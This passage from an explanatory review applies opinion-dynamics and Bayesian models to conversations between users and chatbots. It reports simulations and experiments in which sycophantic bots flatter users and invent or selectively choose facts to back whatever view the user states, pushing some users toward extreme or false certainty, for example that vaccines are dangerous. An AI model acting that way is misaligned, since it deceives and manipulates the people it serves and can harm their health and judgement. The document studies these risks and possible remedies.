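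Mäs and Flache also tested the idea in a laboratory. Participants had to choose a location between two towns for a new leisure centre. Each received three arguments, two favouring one town and one favouring the other. They then had three computer exchanges with people who leaned the same way, followed by four with people who leaned the other way. Some participants saw only their partner's opinion, some only an argument, and some both.

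The researchers measured the split between the two sides with an index based on the distances between participants' opinions. During the like-minded exchanges, the index rose by 1.71 points per exchange among participants who saw only arguments and by 1.91 among those who saw both arguments and opinions. It fell slightly among those who saw only opinions, but the change was not statistically significant. The later exchanges with the other side more than reversed the increase, lowering the index by about 2.7 points per exchange in both groups that saw arguments.

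The experiment supports the argument model, though it was small and its design favoured the effect. Mäs and Flache analysed 96 people after dropping six of their 18 sessions because too many participants did not lean toward the town that most of their arguments favoured. Everyone leaning toward one town had received the same argument for the other, so like-minded partners could give each other new arguments only for the town they both favoured. The differences between the conditions were only just statistically significant.

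If the effect does come from arguments, the Baumann equation omits the fact that people run out of new ones. It gives a person the same push each time they hear the same view, whereas in the argument model, two people who have told each other everything they know can no longer influence each other. Whether a long conversation with a chatbot keeps strengthening an opinion may therefore depend on whether the chatbot keeps producing reasons the user hasn't heard, which a language model can do for much longer than most friends can.

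Approval could also strengthen an opinion without any new arguments. Starnini and colleagues describe a model by Sven Banisch and Eckehard Olbrich in which people learn from social feedback, much as they might from a reward. People become more convinced of a view they express when others agree with it, and less convinced when others disagree. If each response closes a tenth of the gap between a person's conviction and the feedback, and agreement counts as 1, then a conviction of 0.20 rises to 0.28 after the first agreement and to 0.35 after the second. With further agreement, it approaches 1 but never passes it. The person might be better described as becoming more certain than as becoming more extreme, since the view they express stays the same.

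### Biased assimilation

The way people read evidence may also strengthen their opinions. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues, people with opposing views saw the same inconclusive evidence, and both sides became more extreme. They tended to accept findings that suited them and look for flaws in the rest, a tendency psychologists call biased assimilation.

Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, added this bias to DeGroot's averaging rule. Their opinions run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 is neutral. Consider one person with opinion x whose sources of information have an average opinion of s and do not react to them. The person's next opinion is

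(wx + x^b s) / (w + x^b s + (1 − x)^b (1 − s))

Here w is the weight the person gives to their current opinion, and b is the strength of the bias. The person multiplies their sources' support for the position by x^b, and the opposition by (1 − x)^b. A supporter therefore discounts opposition more heavily than support. If b is 0, both factors equal 1 and the rule is ordinary averaging.

The table follows a person who starts at 0.7, with w = 1.

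| Strength of bias (b) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next opinion if sources are balanced (s = 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Eventual opinion if sources are balanced (s = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Eventual opinion if sources agree with the person (s = 0.7) | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1 | 1 |

When b is below 1, the person always settles at the same intermediate opinion, wherever they started. If their sources lean to one side, they settle further to that side than the sources themselves. When b is above 1, Dandekar and colleagues prove that the person has a tipping point. Anyone above it moves all the way to 1, and anyone below it moves all the way to 0. For b = 2, the tipping point is 1 − s. If s = 0.3, the tipping point is 0.7, so a supporter at 0.8 would become more extreme even though their sources are mostly against them.

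With a strong enough bias, then, a person can become more extreme without agreement, and a chatbot that presented both sides fairly would not prevent this. Agreement still matters because it moves the tipping point. If the sources lean toward the position at 0.7, the tipping point for b = 2 falls to 0.3, and even a mild opponent at 0.4 ends up fully supporting it.

Dandekar and colleagues also studied networks of two groups whose members interact more within their own group. These networks polarised if b was at least 1. If b was smaller, the groups either kept disagreeing or reached agreement, depending on how homophilous they were. Starnini and colleagues describe an extension of the argument model in which people are less likely to accept an argument the further it lies from their own opinion. If this bias is strong enough, two camps form even without homophily, when people choose their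 partners at random.

### Experiments with discussion groups

Psychologists have long studied discussion among like-minded people under the name of group polarisation. As *Knowledge through social networks* notes, "polarisation" can mean either that people move apart or that a whole group moves toward one extreme. Group polarisation refers to the second.

According to *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995), more than 200 studies had found that discussion makes people's attitudes more extreme if everyone in the group leans the same way at the start. In one of the earliest, French students who liked de Gaulle and disliked Americans held both attitudes more strongly after talking. *Making better decisions in groups* cites evidence that the effect also appears outside the laboratory. Juries shift toward harsher or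 more lenient verdicts after deliberating, and panels of judges take more extreme courses of action than their members' initial preferences would suggest.

Psychologists usually explain the effect in two ways, and both have experimental support. The first is the exchange of arguments. In some experiments, people became more extreme after reading new arguments without knowing what anyone else thought. The second is social comparison, in which people want to be a little better than average in the direction their group admires. When they discover that others share their view more than they expected, they move further in that direction to stay ahead. In some experiments, people became more extreme after just seeing how others answered.

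That last result seems to conflict with Mäs and Flache's experiment, in which seeing a partner's opinion had no effect. The topic might explain the difference, since people gain little admiration for favouring one invented town over another. But *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* also reports controlled experiments in which people moved toward the opinions they saw, in proportion to how far those opinions were from their own. If that rule held exactly, seeing an opinion identical to one's own would have no effect. The evidence that agreement alone strengthens opinions is therefore weaker than the evidence that new arguments do.

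Brauer and colleagues tested another explanation, that people become more extreme partly because they keep stating their own view. They put 140 students into groups of four who broadly agreed on five political issues, such as national health care. The students met in pairs for one minute at a time, on a fixed schedule that controlled how often each student spoke and heard about each issue. Students became more extreme on issues they had spoken about more often. The effect was larger in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments and built on them. In a second experiment, they told some groups to use one another's arguments and others to avoid doing so. Repeated expression again had a larger effect in the groups that used them.

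This may be the finding from group research most relevant to chatbots. A user who talks at length about a political question states their own view many times, and a sycophantic assistant repeats the user's arguments and builds on them. The finding also makes the assistant's effect harder to measure, because some of the change might have occurred if the user had only written down their opinion several times.

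Group polarisation can occur without reinforcement. Turner and Smaldino (2020), in *Stubborn extremism as a potential pathway to group polarization*, propose that it can arise because people with more extreme opinions are more stubborn. The group's average opinion then becomes more extreme, as in the averaging models with stubborn extremists, but nobody moves beyond the most extreme starting opinion. Readers of a study that reports only the average could mistake this shift for reinforcement. Better evidence of reinforcement would be a group whose members all end up more extreme than its most extreme member was at the start.

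Becoming more extreme can be rational. *Making better decisions in groups* points out that it may make sense to strengthen a weak preference after hearing new arguments for it. The risk comes from hearing arguments for only one side. When people with diverse views deliberate, the group's average opinion often becomes more moderate, according to research on organised public deliberation cited in *Effects of controversial contexts on opinion changes through discussion*.

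### Evidence from social networks

Laboratory discussions last minutes, so researchers have also looked for reinforcement over months among people who share a social network. In *Opinion Dynamics of Online Social Network Users*, Kozitsin (2021) followed about 1.6 million users of VKontakte, Russia's most popular social network, at three points in 2018. He estimated their attitudes to President Putin from the accounts they subscribed to, on a scale from 0 (strong opponent) to 1 (strong supporter).

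Among users who already leaned clearly to one side, those whose friends held similar or stronger views on that side were relatively likely to become more extreme, and those whose friends were moderate on average were the least likely. This is roughly what reinforcement predicts. But users whose friends were clearly on the opposite side were also relatively likely to become more extreme, whereas in the Baumann model such friends would pull them toward the other side. Kozitsin describes the results as mixed support for the idea that like-minded contact radicalises people.

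The data do not show what caused these changes. Friends may have subscribed to the same new account because of the same event, such as the presidential election that took place between the first two measurements. Subscriptions are also an imperfect measure of opinion, since someone may follow a new page without changing their mind.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that avoids most of these problems. The researchers recruited 23,377 American Facebook users and showed some of them less content from like-minded sources between late September and late December 2020, a period that included a presidential election. Such sources supplied most of what Americans saw on Facebook, but the researchers concluded that they were not polarising.

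This counts against a strong version of reinforcement, in which opinions would soon drift back toward the middle if like-minded content were removed. A weaker or slower version could still be true. Political information and news made up only a small fraction of what people saw from like-minded sources, so many of the posts the experiment removed could not have affected anyone's politics. The Baumann equation also has no fixed unit of time, and if opinions fade over years, three months would be too short to detect the change.

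## The feedback with one user and one assistant

A conversation between one user and one assistant is much simpler to model than a network. Nobody chooses whom to talk to, so the model can leave out homophily. It needs only one rule for each link of the feedback loop. The calculations in the next three subsections apply the network models to this case. They are original illustrations with an invented user, not findings about real users.

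Let x be the user's opinion and b the position that the reply expresses. The gain, g, is the strength of the reply divided by the strength of the user's opinion, so b = gx. Suppose the user's support for restricting cars in the city centre is 0.3. A reply at 0.3 has a gain of 1 and mirrors the user's opinion, while a reply at 0.45 has a gain of 1.5 and amplifies it. With a gain between 0 and 1, the assistant takes the user's side, but more mildly.

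### Users who move toward the reply

In an averaging model with an anchor, the user's next opinion is a mixture of three things:

x(t+1) = A x(0) + M x(t) + R b(t)

A is the weight of the anchor, the opinion the user started with. M is the weight of the user's current opinion (M for memory), and R is the weight of the reply. The weights sum to 1. In this example, A and R are both 0.15, M is 0.70, and the user's starting opinion is 0.3. A reply can be at most 1, which stands for complete support.

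If the gain is 1.5, the first reply is at 0.45, and the user's opinion moves to 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.70 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.45, or about 0.32. The next reply is then slightly stronger. The table shows the user's opinion over a longer conversation.

| Opinion after round | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 50 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| g = 1 (mirroring) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
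| g = 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| g = 2 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Mirroring has no effect because the starting opinion, the current opinion and the reply are all 0.3, so any average of them is also 0.3. With a gain of 1.5, the user's support doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, and the first half of that rise takes about nine rounds. With a gain of 2, support rises by 0.045 every round until it passes 0.5. By then the reply has reached its maximum of 1, and the user's support settles at 0.65, halfway between the starting opinion and complete support.

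As long as the replies stay below 1, the user settles at

x(0) × A / (A − R(g − 1))

The denominator reaches zero when g = 1 + A/R, which is 2 in this example. At or above this critical gain, only the limit on the replies stops the user's opinion from growing forever. If the anchor weighed twice as much as the replies, the critical gain would be 3. Without an anchor it would be 1, so even slight amplification would eventually move the user to complete support.

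The limit makes the critical gain less important. In this example, the user ends up at 0.65 with any gain above about 1.54, and a higher gain only gets them there sooner.

Mirroring slows the user's return to their original opinion after something else makes them more extreme, but it does not make them more extreme by itself. Suppose a documentary raises the user's support from 0.3 to 0.5. If the assistant keeps expressing support of 0.3, the extra 0.2 shrinks by 30% per round, and the user is down to 0.33 after five rounds. If the assistant mirrors the user's opinion as it changes, the extra support shrinks by only 15%, and the user is still at 0.39. This is positive feedback, but it is too weak to produce runaway growth.

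### Users who treat each reply as a push

In the Baumann equation, a user who hears only from the assistant changes at the rate

dx/dt = −x + K tanh(αb)

As before, K is the strength of influence, α is how controversial the topic is, and −x pulls the opinion toward zero. Opinions and replies have no upper limit here, so an opinion of 3 is not three times as strong as complete support in the previous example.

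If the assistant mirrors the user, b equals x and the equation becomes

dx/dt = −x + K tanh(αx)

The network model's condition for growth, Kαn > 1, becomes Kα > 1 because the user always hears from exactly one source. Above this threshold, a mild opinion grows even though the assistant only returns the user's own view. With K = 3 and α = 0.05, Kα is 0.15, and an opinion that starts at 0.3 fades toward indifference. If α rises to 3 with K unchanged, Kα is 9, and the same opinion reaches about 2 after one unit of time and settles at almost exactly 3, where the push and the pull balance.

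For other gains, the condition becomes gαK > 1. When α is 3, a gain of 0.2 is more than enough to meet it. The table shows where a user who starts at 0.3 ends up under each rule.

| Gain | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging with an anchor | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Reinforcement, α = 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement, α = 3 | 2.80 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

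In the first row, the result depends on whether the reply is stronger or weaker than the user's own view. In the third row, the strength of the reply hardly matters as long as the reply takes the user's side. For example, if an assistant agrees with the user but expresses the view only a fifth as strongly, the user becomes more moderate in the first row and more extreme in the third.

The reinforcement results assume the user talks to the assistant continuously. If the conversations are short and fill only a fifth of the user's time, the average push is a fifth as large, and with α = 3 the opinion settles at 0.56 instead of 3. If they fill 5%, a little over an hour a day, the opinion fades to zero.

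They also depend on what happens to opinions between conversations. Chuang and Rogers (2023) point out in their review, *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics*, that no psychological theory supports the pull toward neutral in the Baumann equation. Replacing −x with −(x − x(0)) would instead pull users back toward the opinion they started with. With mirroring, the user from the example then settles at 3.30 when α is 3, and at 0.35 when α is 0.05. The second rise is small, but mirroring now makes every user with an opinion at least slightly more extreme. With the pull toward neutral, users became indifferent when αK was below 1 and extreme when it was above 1, but few people become indifferent to politics because they stop talking about it for a while.

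### A position or a push?

The two rules differ over whether a reply is a position to move toward or a further push in the same direction. Chuang and Rogers define an assimilation force as one that grows with the distance between the message and the person's opinion, and a reinforcement force as one that depends only on the message.

A chatbot's reply can contain both a position and a reason. If a user suggests charging drivers a small fee and the chatbot answers that "a small fee sounds about right", it has stated a position, which gives the user no grounds for a more extreme view. If it answers that a similar fee cut traffic in another city, it has given a reason that would also support a larger fee or a complete ban.

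Lorenz, Neumann and Schröder, in *Individual attitude change and societal dynamics*, include both kinds of influence in one model and call the push "contagion". A simple way to combine them for a user and an assistant is

change in x = u(b − x) + vb

where u is the strength of assimilation and v the strength of reinforcement. Leaving aside any anchor or decay, a supportive reply makes the user more extreme if the gain is above u/(u + v). If the two are equally strong, this happens whenever the reply is more than half as strong as the user's own view. Mirroring is a particularly useful case for an experiment, because the first term is then zero.

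Few experiments have isolated this case. *Polarization on Social Media* (2024) describes an experiment in which people recruited on Facebook gave their opinions before and after reading arguments from different ideological positions. They generally moved toward the position of the argument, and more so if they felt ideologically similar to its source. This is consistent with averaging, but the analysis could not have detected reinforcement when an argument matched the reader's opinion, because the fitted equation multiplies every shift by the distance between the two and so predicts no shift when they match.

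Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which a mostly supportive chatbot weakened people's leanings, gives a more direct hint. An averaging model can explain this if the chatbot's replies supported the participant's side more mildly than the participant did. The result is more difficult to explain with a pure reinforcement model, in which even mild support should have made people's views more extreme. However, people may treat advice about money as a position more readily than they would a reply about politics.

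In Mäs and Flache's experiment, arguments made people more extreme but opinions alone did not. This suggests that a chatbot that keeps supplying new reasons for a user's view is more likely to make the user more extreme than one that just agrees.

### A recommender that learns from clicks

Researchers studied a single user in a loop with a machine before chatbots became common. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) models a person who gets news from a website that tries to maximise clicks. The user follows the averaging rule with an anchor, and one simulation uses the same weights and starting opinion as the example above. Instead of replies, the user sees one article at a time, each either fully for the user's side (+1) or fully against it (−1).

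After each headline, the user's opinion moves toward the article's position. The user then clicks on the article with probability

1/2 + xp/2

where p is the article's position. At an opinion of 0.3, the user clicks on 65% of supporting articles and 35% of opposing ones. The recommender keeps track of how often the user has clicked on each kind. It starts by showing one of each in random order. From then on, it shows the kind with the higher click rate with probability 1 − ε and the other kind with probability ε. If the rates are equal, it picks at random.

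Rossi and colleagues deliberately assume that a headline changes the simulated user's opinion whether or not the user clicks on it. The user prefers to click on agreeable articles, but every article influences the user's opinion in the same way, so any bias in that opinion must come from the recommender's choices.

Suppose supporting articles get more clicks. The recommender then shows them with probability 1 − ε, and the average position of the articles is (1 − ε) − ε, or 1 − 2ε. In the long run, the user's average opinion approaches

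(A x(0) + R(1 − 2ε)) / (A + R)

With ε = 0.05, this is (0.15 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.90) / 0.30 = 0.60, so the recommender has doubled the user's support just by optimising for clicks.

The randomness in the recommender's choices controls both how extreme the user becomes and how much the user clicks. The following values come from the paper's formulas, for the same user.

| Chance of showing the less popular side (ε) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
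|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual opinion | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Articles clicked | 50% | 54.5% | 60% | 77% | 82.5% |

Completely random recommendations make the user's opinion milder, because the articles are then neutral on average. To leave that opinion at 0.30, the recommender would have to show the less popular side 35% of the time, and it would get many fewer clicks than with ε = 0.05.

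Part of the increase in clicks comes from the change in the user's opinion. If it had stayed at 0.3, a recommender with ε = 0.05 would have got clicks on 63.5% of its articles. The remaining 13.5 percentage points arise because the user became more extreme and so more likely to click on one-sided articles. The recommender has no information about opinions and is not designed to change them, but it gets more clicks when they become extreme. Rossi and colleagues also show that the relation between extra clicks and the change in opinion depends only on the user, so adjusting the randomness, ε, cannot produce one without the other.

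The recommender can also end up favouring the side the user disagrees with. After the first two articles, there is about a 13% chance that our user has clicked on the opposing one and ignored the supporting one. The recommender then shows mostly opposing articles, which lower the user's support and make further clicks on opposing articles more likely. If this continues, the user settles at −0.30 and opposes the restrictions they used to support. This reversal can last only if the starting opinion is weak enough compared with the influence of the articles. In simulations with a stronger anchor (0.20, against 0.10 for the articles), it stopped happening to users who started beyond about 0.45.

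### How a chatbot differs from a recommender

In Rossi and colleagues' model, the user becomes more extreme under pure averaging mainly because the articles are so one-sided. For a user at 0.3, an article at 1 has a gain of 3.3. If supporting articles were at 0.3 and opposing ones at −0.3, the user would stay close to 0.3 even if the recommender nearly always chose supporting ones. A recommender has to pick from what others have written, and strongly partisan articles may be the only ones available. A chatbot writes each reply for its user, so it can match a mild opinion precisely. Under averaging, this makes the chatbot less dangerous than the recommender, unless it amplifies the user's opinion.

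A chatbot can also give a stronger reply when a user's support rises from 0.3 to 0.6, whereas the recommender, once it has settled on a side, keeps showing the same mixture of articles. The chatbot is less likely to get the user's side wrong, too, because users usually say what they think, while the recommender has to infer it from a few clicks.

A chatbot can also agree and disagree in the same message. It might call the restrictions a good idea, explain how they would clean the air, and point out that some shops could lose customers. The recommender in the model can only balance an article by showing a different one later, which the user might not click on. The position of a mixed reply is hard to measure, because the user may remember the agreement and forget the objection, or the reverse.

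Rossi and colleagues' recommender has a single setting, ε, that makes it less one-sided. Chatbot developers have no exact equivalent, but they can instruct the model in plain language. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) points out that such instructions let designers intervene in "more semantically expressive ways" than in an ordinary recommender, and that people without technical training can write them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot and the extra-sycophantic one differed only in their instructions, which told the latter to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". A company could as easily tell its chatbot to raise objections, although it might lose some users' approval, much as the recommender loses clicks when it is made less one-sided.

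### A model of growing certainty

The models so far describe how extreme a user becomes. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, model how certain a user becomes of a false belief. They express the probability p that the user gives to the belief as log-odds:

H = ln(p / (1 − p))

H is 0 when the user thinks the belief is as likely to be true as false, about 2.2 when they give it a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 at 99%. It is negative when they think the belief is probably false.

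Without the assistant, the user drifts between the false view and the accurate one. In the simplest version, both moves happen at the same rate, r, so the user gradually returns to being undecided. The assistant adds a push proportional to the user's current log-odds:

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh(H)

The function sinh(H), the hyperbolic sine, is almost equal to H near zero and then grows exponentially. The number a is the loop gain, which Ghosh and colleagues define as how strongly the assistant echoes the user's belief, multiplied by how much the user likes flattery and lets it influence them. If either factor is zero, there is no feedback.

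Near H = 0, the right-hand side is about (a − 2r)H. When a is below 2r, the user's doubts outweigh the feedback and any certainty fades. When a is above 2r, being undecided becomes unstable and the model has two stable states, one on each side of H = 0. A user who leans slightly toward or against the false belief becomes surer of that view, so the assistant strengthens accurate beliefs as much as false ones.

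This is a reinforcement model, because an assistant that only echoes the user can make them more certain. It resembles the Baumann equation with a mirroring assistant, where the split occurs at αK = 1. In the Baumann equation, growth stops because the push levels off, but here it stops because the user's doubts eventually grow faster than the push.

How certain the user becomes depends on how far a is above the threshold. When r = 0.5, the threshold is a = 1, and solving the equation gives these values for a user who leans slightly toward the false belief.

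| Loop gain (a) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 | 10.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual probability given to the false belief | 50% | 68% | 84% | 90% | 99% |

A user just above the threshold ends up only moderately confident, although Ghosh and colleagues describe convictions beyond it as "unshakeable". The loop gain must be nearly eleven times the threshold for a user to reach the 99% confidence that Chandra and colleagues call catastrophic.

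The threshold also becomes less important if the user is already inclined to one side. Suppose the user moves toward the false belief at a rate of 0.6 and away from it at 0.4. Without the assistant, they settle at a probability of 60%. This rises gradually with the loop gain, to 68% at a gain of 0.5 and 82% at a gain of 1. A second stable state, on the accurate side, appears only when the loop gain exceeds about 1.7. Below that, the user ends up favouring the false belief even if they start out confident that it is wrong.

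### Evidence that breaks the loop or strengthens it

Ghosh and colleagues also let the assistant look up information and show the user its sources. Accurate evidence adds a constant push toward the accurate view. The size of that push depends on how reliable the evidence is and how much weight the user gives it.

The user with r = 0.5 and a loop gain of 2 is 90% sure of the false belief. A push of 0.5 lowers this to only about 87%, because the feedback offsets most of it. But if the push exceeds about 0.9, the stable state on the false side disappears and the user moves to the accurate side. They stay there even if the evidence then stops, because the same feedback now supports the accurate belief. If the model is right, a few weak corrections could seem useless even though stronger ones would have a large and lasting effect.

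True information does not counter the feedback if the assistant selects it to please the user. Ghosh and colleagues model this by making the evidence favour the user's belief in proportion to its strength. The evidence then adds to the loop gain instead of opposing it. This can happen even to a user who is immune to flattery, as long as they trust the sources. This is consistent with Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts, rather than validation, changed people's attitudes. The user's trust in selected facts may therefore matter more to the loop than the liking for flattery that Ghosh and colleagues emphasise.

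They suggest a way to test an assistant for this behaviour. A user who is undecided about a topic could start separate conversations, leaning slightly one way in some and slightly the other way in the rest. If the assistant gives conflicting evidence depending on which way the user leans, it may be sycophantic. The test measures only the assistant's half of the loop, which is much easier to measure than the user's.

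Ghosh and colleagues chose the rates and gains to illustrate what the equation can do, and did not fit any of these numbers to data from users. One unit of time in the model could be a minute or a month. The equation shows that a loop of this kind can have a tipping point, but nobody can yet use it to tell whether a particular person is near one.

The model also keeps the loop gain fixed and includes only the user and the assistant. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, connects many such users in a social network with a few well-informed people who move steadily toward the accurate view. Contact with these people partly cancels the feedback from the assistant. The paper also describes a model by P. Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic when the user is satisfied, which makes false beliefs grow faster.

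*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) fits a model of two-way influence to 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people. The model tracks whether each message endorsed a delusion, not how certain the user was.

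## Models of a user who updates beliefs correctly

In the model by Ghosh and colleagues, users become certain of a false belief partly because they like flattery. In two other models, both from February 2026, users don't care whether the chatbot agrees with them, never forget anything, and weigh each piece of evidence exactly as probability theory requires. They can still become almost certain of something false, because they are mistaken about how the chatbot chooses what to tell them.

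### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose a user gives a probability of 0.60 to the claim that charging drivers would cut traffic in their city. They then read a report on a similar charge elsewhere. If the claim is true, 3/5 of such reports are favourable, and if it is false, 2/5 are. After a favourable report, the user's new probability is

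(0.60 × 3/5) / (0.60 × 3/5 + 0.40 × 2/5) = 0.36 / 0.52 = 0.692

The numerator is the probability that the claim is true and the report is favourable, and the denominator is the total probability of a favourable report. After an unfavourable report, the same calculation gives 0.24 / 0.48, or 0.50.

The arithmetic is easier with odds. The user starts with odds of 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5. A favourable report multiplies the odds by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5), and an unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. A favourable and an unfavourable report therefore cancel out, so only the difference between the two counts matters. A user who starts undecided needs 12 more favourable reports than unfavourable ones to become 99% sure.

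These numbers are right only if the reports reach the user regardless of their content. If a friend passes on only favourable reports, another favourable one is hardly evidence.

### A simulated conversation

Chandra and colleagues simulate a user who is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation they are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states a view, chosen at random in proportion to their beliefs. Someone who gives a probability of 30% to "vaccines are dangerous" says so in 30% of rounds.
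2. The bot privately looks up two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false claim.
3. The bot reports one fact. With probability π, it chooses whatever would most strengthen the view the user has just stated, and makes something up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot always picks at random and tells the truth.

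In one of the paper's examples, the day's facts are a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. If the user has just expressed a worry about vaccines, a sycophantic reply either mentions the allergic reaction or falsely claims that the study did find a link. If the user had called vaccines safe, the bot would have picked something reassuring, and in neither case is it trying to convince the user of a particular view.

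Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Every user started out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous, and a conversation counted as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure.

With an impartial bot (π = 0), this rarely happened. The settings imply a rate below 1%, from users who happen to get a long run of misleading facts. The rate was already significantly higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it kept rising with π, reaching 50% when every reply was sycophantic. In that case, the other half became just as certain that vaccines are safe, but they had no better grounds, since the bot ignored the facts for both groups.

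Chandra and colleagues say that at full sycophancy, the direction in which a user's beliefs move depends on the opinion they first express, but their model's settings imply a looser connection. After the first reply, the user is 60% sure of the view they stated, so there is a 40% chance that they state the opposite view next and the bot supports that instead. Calculating from these settings gives a probability of about 74% that the user ends up favouring the view they stated first.

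If the bot instead made up every fact at random, regardless of the user's view, only about 23% of users would reach the threshold within 100 rounds.

### When a false belief sustains itself

Suppose a user has become almost certain of the false claim and so states it in nearly every round. Sycophantic replies then support the claim, and only the remaining replies can correct the user. The table gives the chance, calculated from the settings above, that the next fact points to the truth.

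| Share of sycophantic replies (π) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot that makes up facts when necessary | 60% | 54% | 42% | 30% | 0% |
| Bot that reports only true facts | 60% | 58% | 53% | 48% | 36% |

If the chance is above 50%, the user sees more evidence for the truth than against it and will eventually recover. Below 50%, the false belief tends to sustain itself. For a bot that makes things up, the dividing line is at π = 1/6, or about 17%.

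The spirals at a sycophancy of 10% are therefore temporary. Bad luck and a few flattering replies may make a user more than 99% confident in a false claim, but the user would return to the truth if the conversation went on long enough. The temporary false belief could still do harm, for instance if the user cancelled a vaccination in the meantime.

It is hard to tell which side of the line real chatbots fall on. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Aaron Fanous and others for a rough estimate that π is between 50% and 70% in leading models. But according to Batista and Griffiths, the same study found that models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. The line falls between these two figures, and neither measures exactly what π stands for.

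### True facts chosen to please

An obvious remedy is to stop chatbots from making things up. Chandra and colleagues tested a bot that reports only true facts but, when it is being sycophantic, picks the fact that best supports the user's stated view. They likened it to a chatbot that looks up and cites its sources but was still trained to win approval.

This bot caused far fewer spirals, though the rate was again significantly above that of an impartial bot at π = 0.1. Truthfulness helps because both facts point to the truth 36% of the time, and the bot must then give a worried user a reassuring one. For an undecided user, the bot's selection in one direction cancels its selection in the other, so 60% of replies point to the truth, as with an impartial bot. Most users therefore start moving towards the truth, but those who drift the other way hear more and more facts that support their mistake.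 By calculation, about 15% of users spiral if every reply is sycophantic, compared with 50% if the bot can also make things up.

The simulation probably understates how much damage a bot can do by selecting facts. The researchers gave the bot two facts per round for convenience. With ten, it would have at least one that favoured the false claim in 99.4% of rounds, so having to tell the truth would hardly restrict it. A chatbot that can search the web has far more than ten facts to choose from on a question like vaccine safety.

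Better evidence, however, makes it harder for a false belief to sustain itself. With two facts per round, it can't do so if each fact has more than a 71% chance of pointing to the truth. With ten facts, that threshold rises to 93%.

Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti (2022) had found a similar condition in *Learning from Shared News*, an economic model of news that people get from friends. Some friends in the model pass on only true news that supports one side and otherwise stay silent. People who fully understand this are not systematically misled, because they treat silence as a sign that the friend had unfavourable news. The selection distorts beliefs only if people underestimate it and the news is not very informative. If the news is less informative than a certain threshold, people whose one-sided friends mostly favour one answer eventually become certain of that answer, whether or not it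 is true, and even a slight underestimate can be enough to cause this.

One-sided friends always support the same side, whereas a sycophantic chatbot changes sides when the user does. The test that Ghosh and colleagues suggest could reveal this switching. The news that one-sided friends leave out is harder to notice.

### Users who expect flattery

If the problem comes from users' mistaken assumption about the bot, warning them might solve it. Chandra and colleagues therefore simulated users who know that the bot may be sycophantic but don't know how often. These users start out considering every value of π equally likely. They then compare the bot's replies with their own statements to jointly estimate π and the truth about vaccines.

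A simple case shows how warning users about sycophancy protects them. Suppose a user knows that half the replies come from a sycophantic bot that makes things up, and the rest are impartial. A reply that agrees with the user multiplies the odds that the user is right by only 1.14 instead of 1.5, because the bot would often have agreed anyway. A reply that disagrees must be impartial, so it is as strong as evidence as it would be without the bot.

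In the simulations, spirals became much rarer but did not disappear. Their rate was significantly above the impartial baseline for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5. It declined from 0.6 upward because users quickly noticed that the bot agreed with everything. They then ignored it and stayed close to 50%, so they neither formed a false belief nor learned that vaccines are safe.

When Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies, the rate was above the baseline for π of 0.2 or higher. The truthful bot was more effective against forewarned users than the one that made things up. The researchers suspect that choosing among true facts is harder to detect. Agreement from a truthful bot also deserves more weight, because the bot must at least have found a real fact to report. If the user knows that half its replies are sycophantic, agreement should multiply the odds by 1.38.

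For forewarned users, though, the remaining risk is small. As PPC Land, a news site for the marketing industry, points out, the scale of the chart for these users goes up to only 1.5%, compared with 60% for unsuspecting users. The risk could hardly have been much larger, because a user with correct assumptions about the bot is right at least 99% of the time about claims they are 99% sure of. Averaged over all the levels of sycophancy that the user thought possible, no more than about 1% of conversations can therefore reach a false belief that strong. Nearly all of the spiralling happens to users who wrongly trust the bot, although the paper's title refers to "ideal Bayesians". Chandra and colleagues reply that even small risks matter at this scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who noted that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

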